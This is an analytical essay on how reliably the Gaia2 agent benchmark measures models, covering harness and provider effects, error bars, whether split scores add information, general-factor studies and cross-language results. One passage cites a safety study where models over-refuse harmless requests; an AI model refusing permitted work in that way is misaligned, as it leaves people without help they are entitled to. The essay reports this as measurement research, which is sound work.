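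Moving a benchmark to new software can break it too. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, adapted more than 80 benchmarks to a single testing system and had people review some of the tasks that three leading models failed in at least two thirds of attempts. In all four of the reviewed tasks from Gaia2, the adapted version never triggered the events that the verifier was waiting for, so every agent timed out whatever it did. MASEval, a separate implementation of Gaia2, carries a warning that its developers haven't yet validated its results against the original. According to its documentation, an agent must continue after the wait tool returns. If a harness stopped the agent there, the agent would fail the cab scenario every time and seem unable to wait for a reply.

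### What Grok-4's scores can support

In 2025 Grok-4 scored 57.5 on search and 8.8 on execution, in tests where its provider's API often returned empty responses. These errors can't easily explain the whole gap if they struck at random. Suppose an empty response ends the run and is equally likely at every step. At least 57.5% of search runs must have escaped, since that many passed. If execution runs have *k* times as many steps as search runs, Grok-4's execution score without the errors could be at most

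$$\frac{8.8}{0.575^{k}}.$$

That is 15.3 if the runs are equally long and 26.6 if execution runs are twice as long. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had almost the same search score, got 39.2 on execution. For Grok-4 to match it, execution runs would have to be about 2.7 times as long, and Grok-4 would have to answer every search question correctly when the API worked.

The errors may have come in bursts, though. Grok-4's search score has a standard error of 3.9 points, which is what 160 single attempts would give. Three attempts at each scenario would give about 2.3. Its scores therefore probably come from one run per split, although the table in the Gaia2 paper says three. With only one run, a temporary problem at the provider could have ruined the score for a whole split. But Grok-4 also scored only 9.4 on ambiguity and 4.4 on adaptability, about half and a quarter of Gemini's scores. To explain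 these results, such problems would have had to affect all three splits but not search.

Grok-4 was therefore probably weaker at changing things on the phone than at finding things, at least in this harness. The scores can't show how much weaker, and they are poor evidence that the model couldn't follow instructions. A count of the runs that ended with an empty response would resolve much of this uncertainty.

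### A fixed format and discarded reasoning

Gaia2's standard harness requires the model to write "Thought:" and "Action:" at each step, with the tool call in a set text format. Some models don't follow this format reliably. Claude, Kimi and Qwen tended to keep writing after a tool call, so Froger and colleagues added stop sequences, which are strings that end the model's turn. They say providers' own tool-calling interfaces largely avoid the problem, and encourage others to report results with either method. In their test of parallel tool calls, changing the harness changed execution scores by between −6.3 and +3.0 points.

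The harness also deletes a model's reasoning after each step and keeps only the "Thought" line and the call. If a model works out which five contacts it still has to edit but doesn't list them in that line, it has to work them out again at the next step. Froger and colleagues say deleting the reasoning matches the intended use of Qwen but may not suit GPT-5 and Claude, which interleave reasoning with tool calls.

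Experiments elsewhere suggest that deleting the reasoning lowers scores by a few points. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) found that keeping it raised scores on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley leaderboard by about 2% to 5%. The models were from the Qwen family, so even these may score somewhat lower in Gaia2's harness. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) also reports consistent gains on agent benchmarks, with the largest on deep search and software engineering. However, *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) found that keeping earlier reasoning lowered Qwen3.8-Flash's average on three of four conversational tasks.

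GPT-5 (high) led Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking by 4.3 points overall on Gaia2, which is within the range of these effects. The order could still be right, because deleting the reasoning may have lowered both models' scores by about the same amount.

### Five models in three harnesses

The clearest evidence on a general-assistant benchmark comes from *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, June 2026), a controlled study. It ran five models in three harnesses on the two easier levels of the first GAIA benchmark, with three attempts at each question. The first harness was a simple loop like Gaia2's. The second had a planner, an actor that carried out the steps and a rater that judged the answer, all running on the same model. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan and then started afresh with the plan and the tools.

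The table gives scores in percent on the 86 level 2 questions. Runs that broke off with an error count as failures.

| Model | Simple loop | Planner, actor, rater | Plan, then execute | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4 | 77.9 | 82.2 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4 | 75.2 | 86.0 | 16.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8 | 69.8 | 65.5 | 14.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3 | 62.0 | 59.7 | 9.7 |
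| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4 | 42.6 | 22.5 | 20.1 |

Within a single harness, the best and worst models were 35 to 64 points apart, so the choice of model mattered more overall than the choice of harness. But the top three models were only 8 to 21 points apart in any one harness, and switching harnesses changed each one's score by 6 to 17 points. Anyone comparing two of these models in different harnesses could easily mistake a harness effect for a difference in ability.

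A provider fault lowered some of the Claude scores. Partway through the study, Anthropic's API began returning an error code that the company's software library didn't recognise. This spoiled 314 Claude runs, all in the two planning harnesses. Without those runs, Opus scores 83.7 in the harness with the rater, ahead of GPT-5.5 and Gemini. In the simple loop, Opus scores 28 points lower and trails GPT-5.5 by 21 points.

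The 28 points probably overstate the effect of the harness. The error occurred in long runs, after the software had trimmed earlier web addresses from the context, so the excluded runs were probably harder than average. The simple loop also had a full web browser instead of web search, and it had no text editor. The two planning harnesses had the same tools, and the gap between them was 4 points for Opus, 11 for Gemini and 20 for Haiku. Starace turned reasoning mode off for every model, so the effects may differ when it is on.

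Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. With the spoiled runs left out, this held on level 1, where the gap was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, but not on level 2, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which covers ten models in seven harnesses, also had mixed results. Models with higher scores varied less between harnesses in how often they earned most of the credit (a correlation of −0.73), but not in how often they earned all of it (+0.16). Gaia2 gives no partial credit, so stronger models may stay sensitive to the harness there too.

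### How one commercial agent reached its score

*Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, July 2026) breaks down the results of Leni, a business agent that Dastidar's company sells. On GAIA's 165 public questions, the underlying model scored about 60% with a minimal set of tools. Dividing the work between a planner and executors raised the score to about 70%, sending each step to a suitable model raised it to about 74%, and checking the results raised it to 75.2%.

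On a spreadsheet benchmark, Leni scored 91.25%. By themselves, Claude Opus 4.6, the model Leni mainly relied on, scored 80.25% and GPT-5.4 scored 78.25%. The system around the model therefore added 11 points, while the two bare models were two points apart. Most of the gain came from prompting and structure, and the checks added only 1.5 points.

These figures are less certain than Starace's. The company tested its own product, and the intermediate GAIA scores are internal estimates. It did not record how it selected the runs behind them. Leni also uses several models, so some of the gain attributed to software comes from adding other models.

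The paper also corrects the company's earlier published GAIA score of 77.6%, which combined different ways of counting. For level 1 it used the best of three attempts, which gave 47 correct answers out of 53, while single attempts gave 44. For level 2 it used single attempts, and for level 3 it drew on more than one set of runs. Counting single attempts throughout gives 75.2%, and counting a question as solved if any run solved it gives 83.0%. The correction is only four questions, but it puts Leni level with Genspark, a rival agent that scored about 75.4%, instead of two points ahead.

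Provider problems can also affect scores. One spreadsheet run coincided with API downtime and scored 356 out of 400, while a rerun two days later scored 365.

### Does the harness matter more than the model?

Published comparisons seem to contradict each other. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that changing the harness moved scores by 8.5 to 13.0 points, while changing the model moved them by 2.5 to 5.0. Shi and colleagues tested eight models on 54 benchmarks and found the opposite, with scores ranging about five times as widely between models as between harnesses.

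Much of this disagreement probably comes from the choice of models. *MedicalHarness* (2026) offers a useful way to see this. It divides the total variation in scores, *SS*ₜ, into parts due to the model, the harness (*SS*ₕ), the interaction between them (*SS*ₘₕ) and repeated runs. The interaction is large when a harness suits some models better than others. The harness's share is

$$\frac{SS_H + SS_{MH}}{SS_T}.$$

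Applying this to the averages in Starace's table gives about 11% for all five models but 39% for the top three. Both figures include some chance variation, because the averages can't separate it from the interaction. Including weak models in the sample makes the choice of model look more important, so someone choosing between leading models has more reason to worry about the harness than someone choosing between a large model and a small one.

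It also matters which harnesses are compared. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested seven models in three harnesses that developers already use for coding (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode). They also reran the same model in the same harness, which most earlier studies hadn't done. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered the result of a median of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the agent in the same harness. On a larger set of about 445 tasks, eight of the 12 differences between harnesses were within five points, while the models were roughly 25 points apart.

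The exceptions went in both directions. OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the others with Qwen3.8-27B, whose answers often hit a length limit that OpenCode didn't handle. But OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hardest tasks. No single correction would convert scores from one harness to another.

Small differences are also hard to detect. Liu and Han estimate that a test with 445 tasks detects a five-point difference about 80% of the time. If Gaia2 scenarios vary about as much, a single run of a 160-scenario split would have the same chance of detecting a difference of roughly eight points.

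### One harness for all, or the best one for each model?

If every model runs in a common harness, with the same prompt, tools and limits, a difference in scores is much easier to attribute to the models. A common harness also prevents developers from gaining an advantage by putting more work into their own model's harness than into a competitor's.

But a common harness can still favor some models over others. Every model ran in OpenClaw, and Kimi got almost nothing from it. Training can also tie a model to a particular harness. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which models fine-tuned on runs from one harness lost as much as 29 points in another. For such a model, a score in an unfamiliar harness is a poor guide to the results its users will get.

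Giving each model its best harness avoids this handicap and shows what a buyer could achieve. However, the score then also reflects the quality of the engineering around the model, which some developers will have worked on more than others. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) notes that on AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for Claude Opus 5 and Meta reported 50.3% for the same model. That 23.4-point difference is far larger than the gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was 7.3 points in Anthropic's table and 3.6 in Meta's. The harness may not be the only reason for the difference, since the two companies could also have used different benchmark versions, time limits or scoring.

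Luck also raises the score when the best of several harnesses is chosen. Suppose three harnesses are equally good and a rerun changes 13% of the results, as in Liu and Han's tests. Taking the highest of three single-run scores on 160 scenarios would add nearly two points on average. *Harness-Bench* guards against this by choosing harnesses on some tasks and scoring them on others.

A leaderboard should give both kinds of score where it can afford to. A common harness is better for comparing models, provided someone first checks that each model's tool calls reach the apps. A score in the developer's recommended harness would then show how much the common one lowers the model's score. If there is money for only one extra test, Starace suggests running an alternative harness, which is often enough to show that a result is fragile.

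### What a split score has to state

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* proposes that evaluators publish a "Harness Card" with each result. A card for a split score needs at least six items.

| Item | What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Name, version, tools, context limit and what it deletes | Kimi 2.6 went from near zero to an average of 66.5 |
| Effort | The setting and any limit on reasoning | GPT-5 scored 26.2 on search at minimal effort and 79.6 at high |
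| Attempts | How many, and whether the score counts one, any or all | Leni scored 75.2 on single attempts and 83.0 on the best of all runs |
| Judge | The model, its prompts and any fixed rules | A plain judge passed many runs that Gaia2's verifier would reject |
| Time limit | The limit, and whether the clock runs while the model generates text | GPT-5 (high) scored 0.0 on time in one mode and 34.4 in the other |
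| Date | When the runs took place, and through which provider | Anthropic's API changed during Starace's study |

Evaluators should also say how many runs ended in a harness or provider error and how they scored them. In Starace's results for Opus with the rater, 180 of 258 attempts at level 2 questions were correct, 32 were wrong and 46 broke off with an error. Counting the broken runs as failures gives 69.8%, and leaving them out gives 84.9%. A reader who saw only the lower score couldn't tell that most of the failures were broken runs rather than wrong answers.

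## Are the seven splits separate abilities?

The seven splits are only partly separate abilities. In the 2025 results, six of the seven put models in nearly the same order, and the noise score adds almost no information to the overall score. The search, ambiguity and time splits each carry some information of their own, although much of the time split's difference comes from model speed. These conclusions come from a small set of related models.

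### The splits overlap by design

Froger and colleagues acknowledge that the core splits are "flavors" and not strictly separate dimensions. In the time scenario about the cab, for example, only the three-minute wait is specific to the time split. The noise and agent-to-agent splits overlap with the others even more, because their scenarios are altered copies of core ones.

This overlap can make scores rise together even if the abilities are separate. Suppose a model's accuracy on each write action rises from 95% to 98%. Its chance of getting five in a row right then rises from 77% to 90%, and nine in a row from 63% to 83%. The model would score higher on every split that needs several write actions, without having learned anything about ambiguity or change.

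The combined scenarios that the team dropped as unnatural could have helped test whether the capabilities are separate. If a model succeeds at searching and at adapting 60% of the time each, and its failures at the two are unrelated, it should succeed in about 36% of scenarios that require both. A clearly higher rate would suggest that the two scores partly reflect the same difficulty.

### Six splits rank models alike

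A rank correlation measures how far two splits agree on the order of the models. It is 1 if they agree completely, 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If *d*ᵢ is the difference between a model's ranks on the two splits, and *n* models have no tied scores, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

For execution and adaptability, the squared rank differences add up to 16 across the 14 entries in the Gaia2 paper's main results, so the correlation is 1 − 96/2730, or 0.96. The table below shows the correlation for every pair, calculated the same way with a small correction for ties.

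| | Execution | Search | Ambiguity | Adaptability | Noise | Agent-to-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.85 | | | | | |
| Ambiguity | 0.89 | 0.93 | | | | |
| Adaptability | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.86 | | | |
| Noise | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.85 | | |
| Agent-to-agent | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.90 | |
| Time | 0.34 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.39 |

Without the time split, the correlations between the other splits average 0.88. The lowest is between search and adaptability, and more than half of the disagreement between those two comes from Grok-4, which came sixth on search and second to last on adaptability.

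Much of the time split's apparent independence comes from one entry, GPT-5 (high), which came first on execution and scored zero on time. Leaving it out raises the correlation between those two splits from 0.34 to 0.63. The time split might rank models much as the others do if the clock stopped while models generated text, but the paper gives exact scores in that mode for only two models, too few to check this.

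The splits correlate much less in the 2026 scores. Across the seven models that Caciolai and colleagues tested in English, the correlations between execution, search, adaptability and ambiguity range from 0.11 to 0.79. These models are all fairly strong, and models that score close together are harder to rank, but this probably doesn't fully explain the lower correlations, because the top seven entries of 2025 still have correlations between 0.71 and 0.89 on the same four splits.

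Newer models may be more specialised. Gemma 4 came second on adaptability and second to last on execution. However, a rank correlation over seven models must reach about 0.79 to pass the usual significance test, and only one of the six pairs does. The 2025 figures may also be too high, because five of those top seven entries are GPT-5 or Claude 4 Sonnet at different settings.

### A shared order of difficulty

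Caciolai and colleagues found that in every language, scores were highest on search, followed by execution, adaptability and ambiguity. The order also mostly held across four sizes of Qwen 3.5. In the one exception they note, a model's execution score dropped almost to its adaptability score.

When the models' scores put the splits in the same order, that order reflects how hard the tasks are. It is not evidence of a single ability that runs from search at the bottom to ambiguity at the top. If every pupil in a class scores higher in spelling than in algebra, the algebra test was harder. To find out whether good spellers are also good at algebra, the teacher has to compare the pupils with each other.

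In the 2026 results, all seven models scored highest on search, then execution, then adaptability, then ambiguity. Yet Qwen 3.6 27B ranked last of the seven on search and third on execution. Models can share an order of difficulty even when their scores on different splits correlate weakly, and annotators could change that order by writing harder search questions.

Correlated scores across models are better evidence of a common ability, which would produce such correlations, but other causes would produce them too. The splits share apps, tools and a strict verifier, so a model that handles those well scores higher on every split. Developers may also improve many separate skills with each new release. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that this inflates correlations between benchmarks, since models go from bad to good at everything over time. He adds that models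 aren't independent subjects as people are, because they learn from overlapping text and developers train them with known benchmarks in mind.

### How wide are the error bars?

Before comparing splits any further, it helps to know how precise the scores are. The Gaia2 paper gives GPT-5 (high)'s execution score as 69.2 ± 2.1. The second number is the standard error, an estimate of how far the score would typically move with another sample of attempts. For a pass rate *p* over *n* independent attempts, it is

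$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With a pass rate of 0.692 and 480 attempts, this gives 2.1 points. But the 480 attempts are three runs of 160 scenarios, and a model that passes a scenario once will probably pass it again. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, warns against pooling repeated answers this way and recommends averaging the attempts at each question, then calculating the error from those averages. If GPT-5's three attempts at each scenario always had the same result, the repeats would add no information and the error would be about 3.7 points. The true error is therefore between 2.1 and 3.7 points.

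Newer scores suggest that the error for GPT-5 (high) is nearer the middle of that range than the bottom. Claude Opus 4.7's three execution measures in 2026 imply that it passed about 69% of scenarios in all three runs, 11% in two, 7% in one and 12% in none. With those results, Miller's method gives an error of 2.8 points, while pooling would give 1.8. For GPT-5.4, the errors are 3.1 and 2.2 points. If GPT-5 (high) was about as consistent as these models, its error was roughly 3 points.

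*evalci* (2026), which introduces software for these calculations, reports that accounting for repeated sampling can more than triple the error. With three attempts per scenario, the error can grow by a factor of at most the square root of 3, or about 1.7. Miller's threefold increase came from a reading test with many questions about each passage.

Gaia2 has a similar problem because its scenarios share ten phones. If the scenarios in a split are spread evenly, about 16 use each phone. A model that struggles with one phone's crowded calendar could fail several scenarios for the same reason, which would push the error above even 3.7.

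Grok-4's execution score of 8.8 ± 2.2 is another sign that it had only one run, since three runs (480 attempts) would give an error of 1.3. The errors for DeepSeek-V3.1 Terminus also fit a single run, as do those for Qwen3-235B Thinking on every split where it scored above zero except execution. But Meta's leaderboard lists three runs for all three models.

The leaderboard also gives GPT-OSS 120B an execution score of 17.9 ± 0.8, while the paper gives 17.9 ± 1.8. The smaller margin may reflect only variation among the three runs, and not the uncertainty from the choice of scenarios.

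These errors matter most when comparing a model's scores on different splits, because the comparison combines the errors of both scores. For two scores near 50%, chance becomes an unlikely explanation once they differ by 6 points if each split has 480 independent attempts, or by 11 points if each has 160. Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking scored 62.1 on execution and 60.6 on search, and a gap that small is no evidence that it executes better than it searches. Its adaptability score of 42.1 is clearly lower than both.

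Two models on the same split are easier to compare because they face the same scenarios. Miller recommends analysing the difference scenario by scenario. If *r* is the correlation between the two models' results, the error of the difference is

$$SE_{A-B}=\sqrt{SE_A^2+SE_B^2-2r\,SE_A\,SE_B}.$$

Claude 4 Sonnet Thinking beat GPT-5 (high) by 1.7 points on adaptability, but that lead could easily be due to chance. Each model's score has an error of 3.9, so the difference between them has an error of 5.5 if their results are uncorrelated and 3.9 if the correlation is 0.5.

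### When is a subscore worth reporting?

Designers of exams for people face the same question about subscores, which are scores for one part of a test. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, counted 363 that report subscores and 91 that don't.

Haberman (2008), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed reporting an observed subscore only if it predicts a person's true subscore better than their total score does. The true subscore is the average the person would get over endless versions of that part of the test.

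This can go against a subscore because it contains fewer questions than the total and is therefore noisier. Its reliability, *r*ₛ, is the share of the differences in observed subscores that reflects true differences. If *r*ₓ is the reliability of the total and *ρ* is the correlation between the true subscore and the true total, the subscore has added value when

$$r_s>\rho^2 r_x.$$

Suppose a subscore has a reliability of 0.85 and the total has a reliability of 0.95. If their true scores correlate at 0.97, the total explains 0.97² × 0.95, or 0.89, of the variation in the true subscore. The subscore itself explains only 0.85, so it adds nothing. If the correlation is 0.70, the total explains only 0.47, and the subscore is worth reporting. The two explain the same amount when the correlation is about 0.95.

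In *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011) applied the rule to an exam for primary school teachers with 30 questions in each of four subjects. Only the mathematics subscore predicted its true subscore better than the total score did (0.85 against 0.76). For science, the total score was the better predictor (0.79 against 0.72). In a survey they describe, 16 of 25 tests in regular use had no subscore with added value.

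They then showed what can go wrong when people act on weak subscores. They divided the mathematics and science questions into three short exams of similar difficulty. On the first, 384 people did well in mathematics and badly in science, so a teacher would usually recommend that they study more science. On each of the other two exams, only 68% of them scored higher in mathematics than in science.

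### Applying the rule to Gaia2

Sinharay and colleagues suggest that a subscore needs about 20 questions and a correlation below about 0.85 with the other subscores, after correcting for measurement error. Gaia2's splits have 160 scenarios each, which is more than enough, but most of them probably correlate too strongly with one another.

The 14 entries are enough for a rough version of Haberman's full test. The table uses the larger standard errors, calculated as if repeated attempts add no information.

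| Split | Explained by the split's own score | Explained by the overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Search | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Ambiguity | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| Adaptability | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Time | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| Noise | 0.92 | 1.01 |
| Agent-to-agent | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The time split passes by a wide margin, search and ambiguity pass clearly, and execution and adaptability barely pass. Noise fails, and its impossible value of 1.01 arises from estimating with so few models. With the smaller standard errors, the noise score and the overall score would be almost equal, at about 0.97. This agrees with the earlier finding that core scores alone predict most of the noise ranking.

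More splits pass than the rank correlations might suggest, because the 14 entries range widely, from Llama 3.3, at 4.4 overall, to GPT-5 (high), at 42.1. An error of three points is small across that range, so nearly all the variation in each split counts as real. The same split is less reliable when the models' scores are closer together. For execution, reliability falls from 0.98 in 2025 to about 0.82 among the seven models of 2026, with the same number of scenarios.

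Whether the agent-to-agent split adds any information also depends on one model, GPT-5 (high), whose low score may come from slowness. Without that model, the split fails, with 0.90 for its own score and 1.04 for the overall score.

The sample of 14 entries is too small for this kind of test, whereas the teacher exam had several thousand candidates. Even if the 14 were independent, a correlation of 0.90 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.71 to 0.97, which covers nearly the whole distance between the two worked examples above. They aren't independent, because they come from seven developers and include only ten different models. GPT-5 appears at three effort levels, and Claude and Qwen3 each appear twice. *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing* (Sinharay, 2019) shows how to test whether a subscore's added value is statistically significant, but a significance test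 would not remove the dependence between related models.

### What the average hides

The seven splits have equal weight in the overall score, but those on which models' scores differ most have more influence on the ranking. Execution and search, which Froger and colleagues consider largely solved, together account for 47% of the variation in the overall score across the 14 entries, while time accounts for about 1.5%.

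Rescaling every split to the same spread would give the time split more influence, but it would also magnify small differences between scores that are all below 9%. Neither method is correct in general, because the right weights depend on what the agent is meant to do.

Models with the same average can also have quite different scores on individual splits. Grok-4 and Qwen3-235B Thinking both scored 15.7 overall, but Grok-4 scored 57.5 on search and 8.8 on execution, while Qwen3 scored 36.2 and 28.1. Even allowing for Grok-4's trouble with empty responses, their averages are a poor basis for choosing between them.

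The overall average also depends on how the clock runs in the time split. Replacing the time scores with those from instant mode raises GPT-5 (high) from 42.1 to 47.0 overall and Claude 4 Sonnet from 34.8 to 37.5. GPT-5's lead grows from 7.3 to 9.5 points, although both models' scores on the other six splits stay the same.

### The case for one general factor

Researchers have studied the same question across more benchmarks and models. They usually use factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying variables that could explain why scores rise and fall together. If one variable explains most of the variation, they call it a general factor.

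Many of these studies find a general factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a single one across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also reports that one factor fits a set of leaderboard benchmarks, though some tests with similar content remain correlated after accounting for it.

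The research group Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. If categories such as mathematics and coding measured unrelated abilities, the correlation between categories should be much lower. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, found a similar correlation, 0.72 across 34 models, between the bug-fixing benchmark SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

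The closest parallel to Gaia2's splits is the set of eight subject areas in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, tested 29 models and concluded that the subject scores don't justify separate claims about ability in each subject. They also found that the questions measured average models precisely but were poor at measuring the strongest models, which are the ones people most want to compare.

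A general factor still may not reflect general ability. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed open models, whose sizes are public, and concluded that the dominant factor was mostly a proxy for model size. A statistical model that explicitly included size fitted the scores better and did not require that factor.

Release date can have the same effect. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* notes that benchmarks covering many years show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Gaia2's 2025 table includes both GPT-4o and GPT-5, so some of the agreement between its splits probably comes from the gap in release dates too.

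### The case for several

The clearest evidence for separate factors comes from tests where the same habit raises one score and lowers another. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variation and fitted badly, while three explained 77%. Models that did well on two tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a third that penalises refusing harmless ones, a negative correlation that no single ability can explain.

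Reporting problems too readily could have a similar effect on Gaia2's ambiguity and execution splits. But scores on the two splits had a correlation of 0.89 in 2025, so any such effect was small compared with the general differences between models.

General ability may also be a poorer summary of recent models than of older ones. Krakauer found that one component explained 92% of the variation in scores on four benchmarks among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among models released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The second figure comes from just four models, which can easily produce such a drop by chance, and he says it can't confirm a second factor.

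Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports one large component in benchmark scores and a second of borderline significance. Models that scored high on the second component, such as Anthropic's Claude, tended to be good at agent tasks and worse at vision and perhaps mathematics. The second component is small compared with the first, but it could matter to someone choosing an agent.

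*APTBench* (2025) finds weak, mostly negative correlations between general benchmarks and agent benchmarks, which is hard to reconcile with Amin's 0.72. A likely reason is that several of the general benchmarks, such as the school mathematics test GSM8K, are now so easy for strong models that their scores show few real differences.

*One Capability or Many?* (2026), a study of 421 model configurations, notes that the number of factors found beside the general one depends as much on the rule for keeping them as on the data. Some researchers keep every factor that explains more variance than a single benchmark would, and others keep only those that explain more than the factors found in random data.

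The *ADELE technical blog* attributes conflicting results partly to collections of benchmarks that don't cover the full range of relevant abilities, and seven splits on one simulated phone are an especially narrow set.

Small samples make the problem worse. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) examined 18 models on agent-safety tests and found that one test pointed in the opposite direction from the others, but removing Meta's models nearly erased the pattern. A factor analysis of Gaia2's 14 entries would be at least as sensitive to which entries are included.

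Even a strong general factor wouldn't prove that the abilities are the same. Tall people usually have long arms and long legs, but arms and legs are still separate. A more direct test is to modify one model and see which scores change. For example, more reasoning raised GPT-5's execution score but lowered its time score. Other such experiments could show that two splits measure different abilities even if they rank every released model in the same order.

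## Do split scores predict how an agent will do elsewhere?

Split scores seem to be a better guide to which model will do best elsewhere than to how often it will succeed. When Caciolai and colleagues translated four of Gaia2's splits into ten languages, the seven models kept almost the same overall order, but each lost between 8.8 and 18.4 points. Translation is a mild change, since the apps, tasks and marking rules stayed the same. The evidence on larger changes, such as moving from a simulated phone to office work, comes mostly from other tests and is less encouraging.

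### From "passes ambiguity scenarios" to "handles ambiguity"

A forecast can be right about which of two models will do better, or about how well one model will do. The ranking is enough for choosing between two assistants, but someone deciding whether to let an assistant change bookings unsupervised needs to know how often it will miss a problem.

An ambiguity score should also predict something that the overall score can't. If the models that pass the most ambiguity scenarios also ask the best questions in a company's booking system, they might do well at both just because they are strong models. It would be better evidence of a distinct ability if the ambiguity score predicted the quality of the questions more accurately than the overall score did. This applies Haberman's rule for subscores to results outside the test.

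Ideally, researchers would change one thing at a time: first the wording, then the apps, then the user's behaviour, and finally the whole job. Translation comes close to changing only the wording.

### The same phone in ten more languages

Caciolai and colleagues translated the requests, phone contents and annotators' expected messages with Gemma 4, an open model. The table shows how many points each model's pass@3 fell from English to the average of the other ten languages.

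| Model | Execution | Search | Adaptability | Ambiguity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.1 | 8.6 | 2.3 | 14.0 | 8.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.3 | 12.6 | 2.6 | 11.9 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1 | 8.9 | 7.4 | 9.6 | 10.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.3 | 16.1 | 9.7 | 9.4 | 11.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 22.3 | 10.0 | 9.3 | 6.2 | 12.0 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 17.3 | 9.5 | 10.5 | 11.7 | 12.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 27.0 | 20.6 | 16.3 | 9.5 | 18.4 |

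Translation lowered Claude's ambiguity score by 12 points but barely changed its adaptability score. This may be because an ambiguity scenario can depend on a small detail of wording, whereas adaptability requests tell the agent what to do if something changes. But Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B lost more points on adaptability than on ambiguity, so the pattern isn't general.

Claude's loss outside English also varied by measure, from 9.1 points on pass@3 to 14.0 on pass@1 and 17.5 on pass-all-3. It still usually solved a scenario within three attempts, but was much less likely to succeed on all three. Its English score is therefore a worse guide to unsupervised work in other languages than it appears from pass@3 alone.

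Larger models still scored lower outside English. Among four versions of Qwen 3.5, the largest, with 397 billion parameters, lost 12.7 points of pass@1 outside English, while the lowest-scoring, with 35 billion, lost 8.1. But the largest started from a much higher English score, so its relative loss was slightly smaller, at about 40% compared with 45%.

These results also allow a rough test of whether scores on each split predict the ability it is meant to test. For each split, the table gives the rank correlation between the seven models' English scores and their average scores on that split in the other languages. The first column uses the English score on the same split, and the second uses the English average over all four splits.

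| Split in other languages | Same split in English | English average |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Search | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Adaptability | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Ambiguity | 0.86 | 0.94 |

Only the adaptability score clearly passes this test. A developer guessing how well a model handles unclear requests in other languages would have done slightly better using its average English score than its English ambiguity score. With only seven models, these figures can change a lot if a few models swap places. Three of the models were also within three points of one another on execution in English, so their order there is partly luck. Still, one might have expected the ambiguity score to pass easily, since the scenarios were translations of the English ones.

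### How much of the language gap is the agent's fault?

A lower score in Japanese could mean that the agent is worse in Japanese, that the translation spoiled the task, or that the verifier rejected correct work. Caciolai and colleagues tried to separate these causes for Claude Opus 4.7. They had a language model examine a sample of failed runs, using the agent's actions, the judge's reasons and the expected solution. Where Claude had passed the same scenario in English, the language model compared the two runs to work out what had gone wrong.

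A mistranslated request tends to make every run of a scenario fail, unlike an agent's own mistakes, which make only some runs fail. The researchers therefore separated the scenarios that Claude never passed in the other language from those it passed at least once, and weighted the two groups by the number of failed runs in each.

| Failed runs | Translation defect | Verifier error | Agent failure |
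|---|---|---|---|
| Claude never passed in that language | 59% | 8% | 33% |
| Claude passed at least once | 12% | 13% | 75% |
| Both, weighted | 34.5% | 10.1% | 55.4% |

These shares depend heavily on the weighting. If the researchers had counted only scenarios that Claude always passed in English and never passed in translation, they would have attributed about 55% of the gap to translation and about 33% to the agent.

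The 55% for agent failures is a share of failed runs, but the main results use pass@3, which counts scenarios rather than runs. Translation probably matters more on that measure. Caciolai and colleagues estimate that translation defects made 6.4% of all scenario-language pairs unsolvable. Claude never solved 17.3% of the scenarios in English, and translation defects explain only about 10% of the cases where it failed in both languages, so those cases account for at most 1.7 of the 6.4 points. At least 4.7 points therefore come from scenarios that Claude could solve in English, and better translations might have closed about half of its 9.1-point gap.

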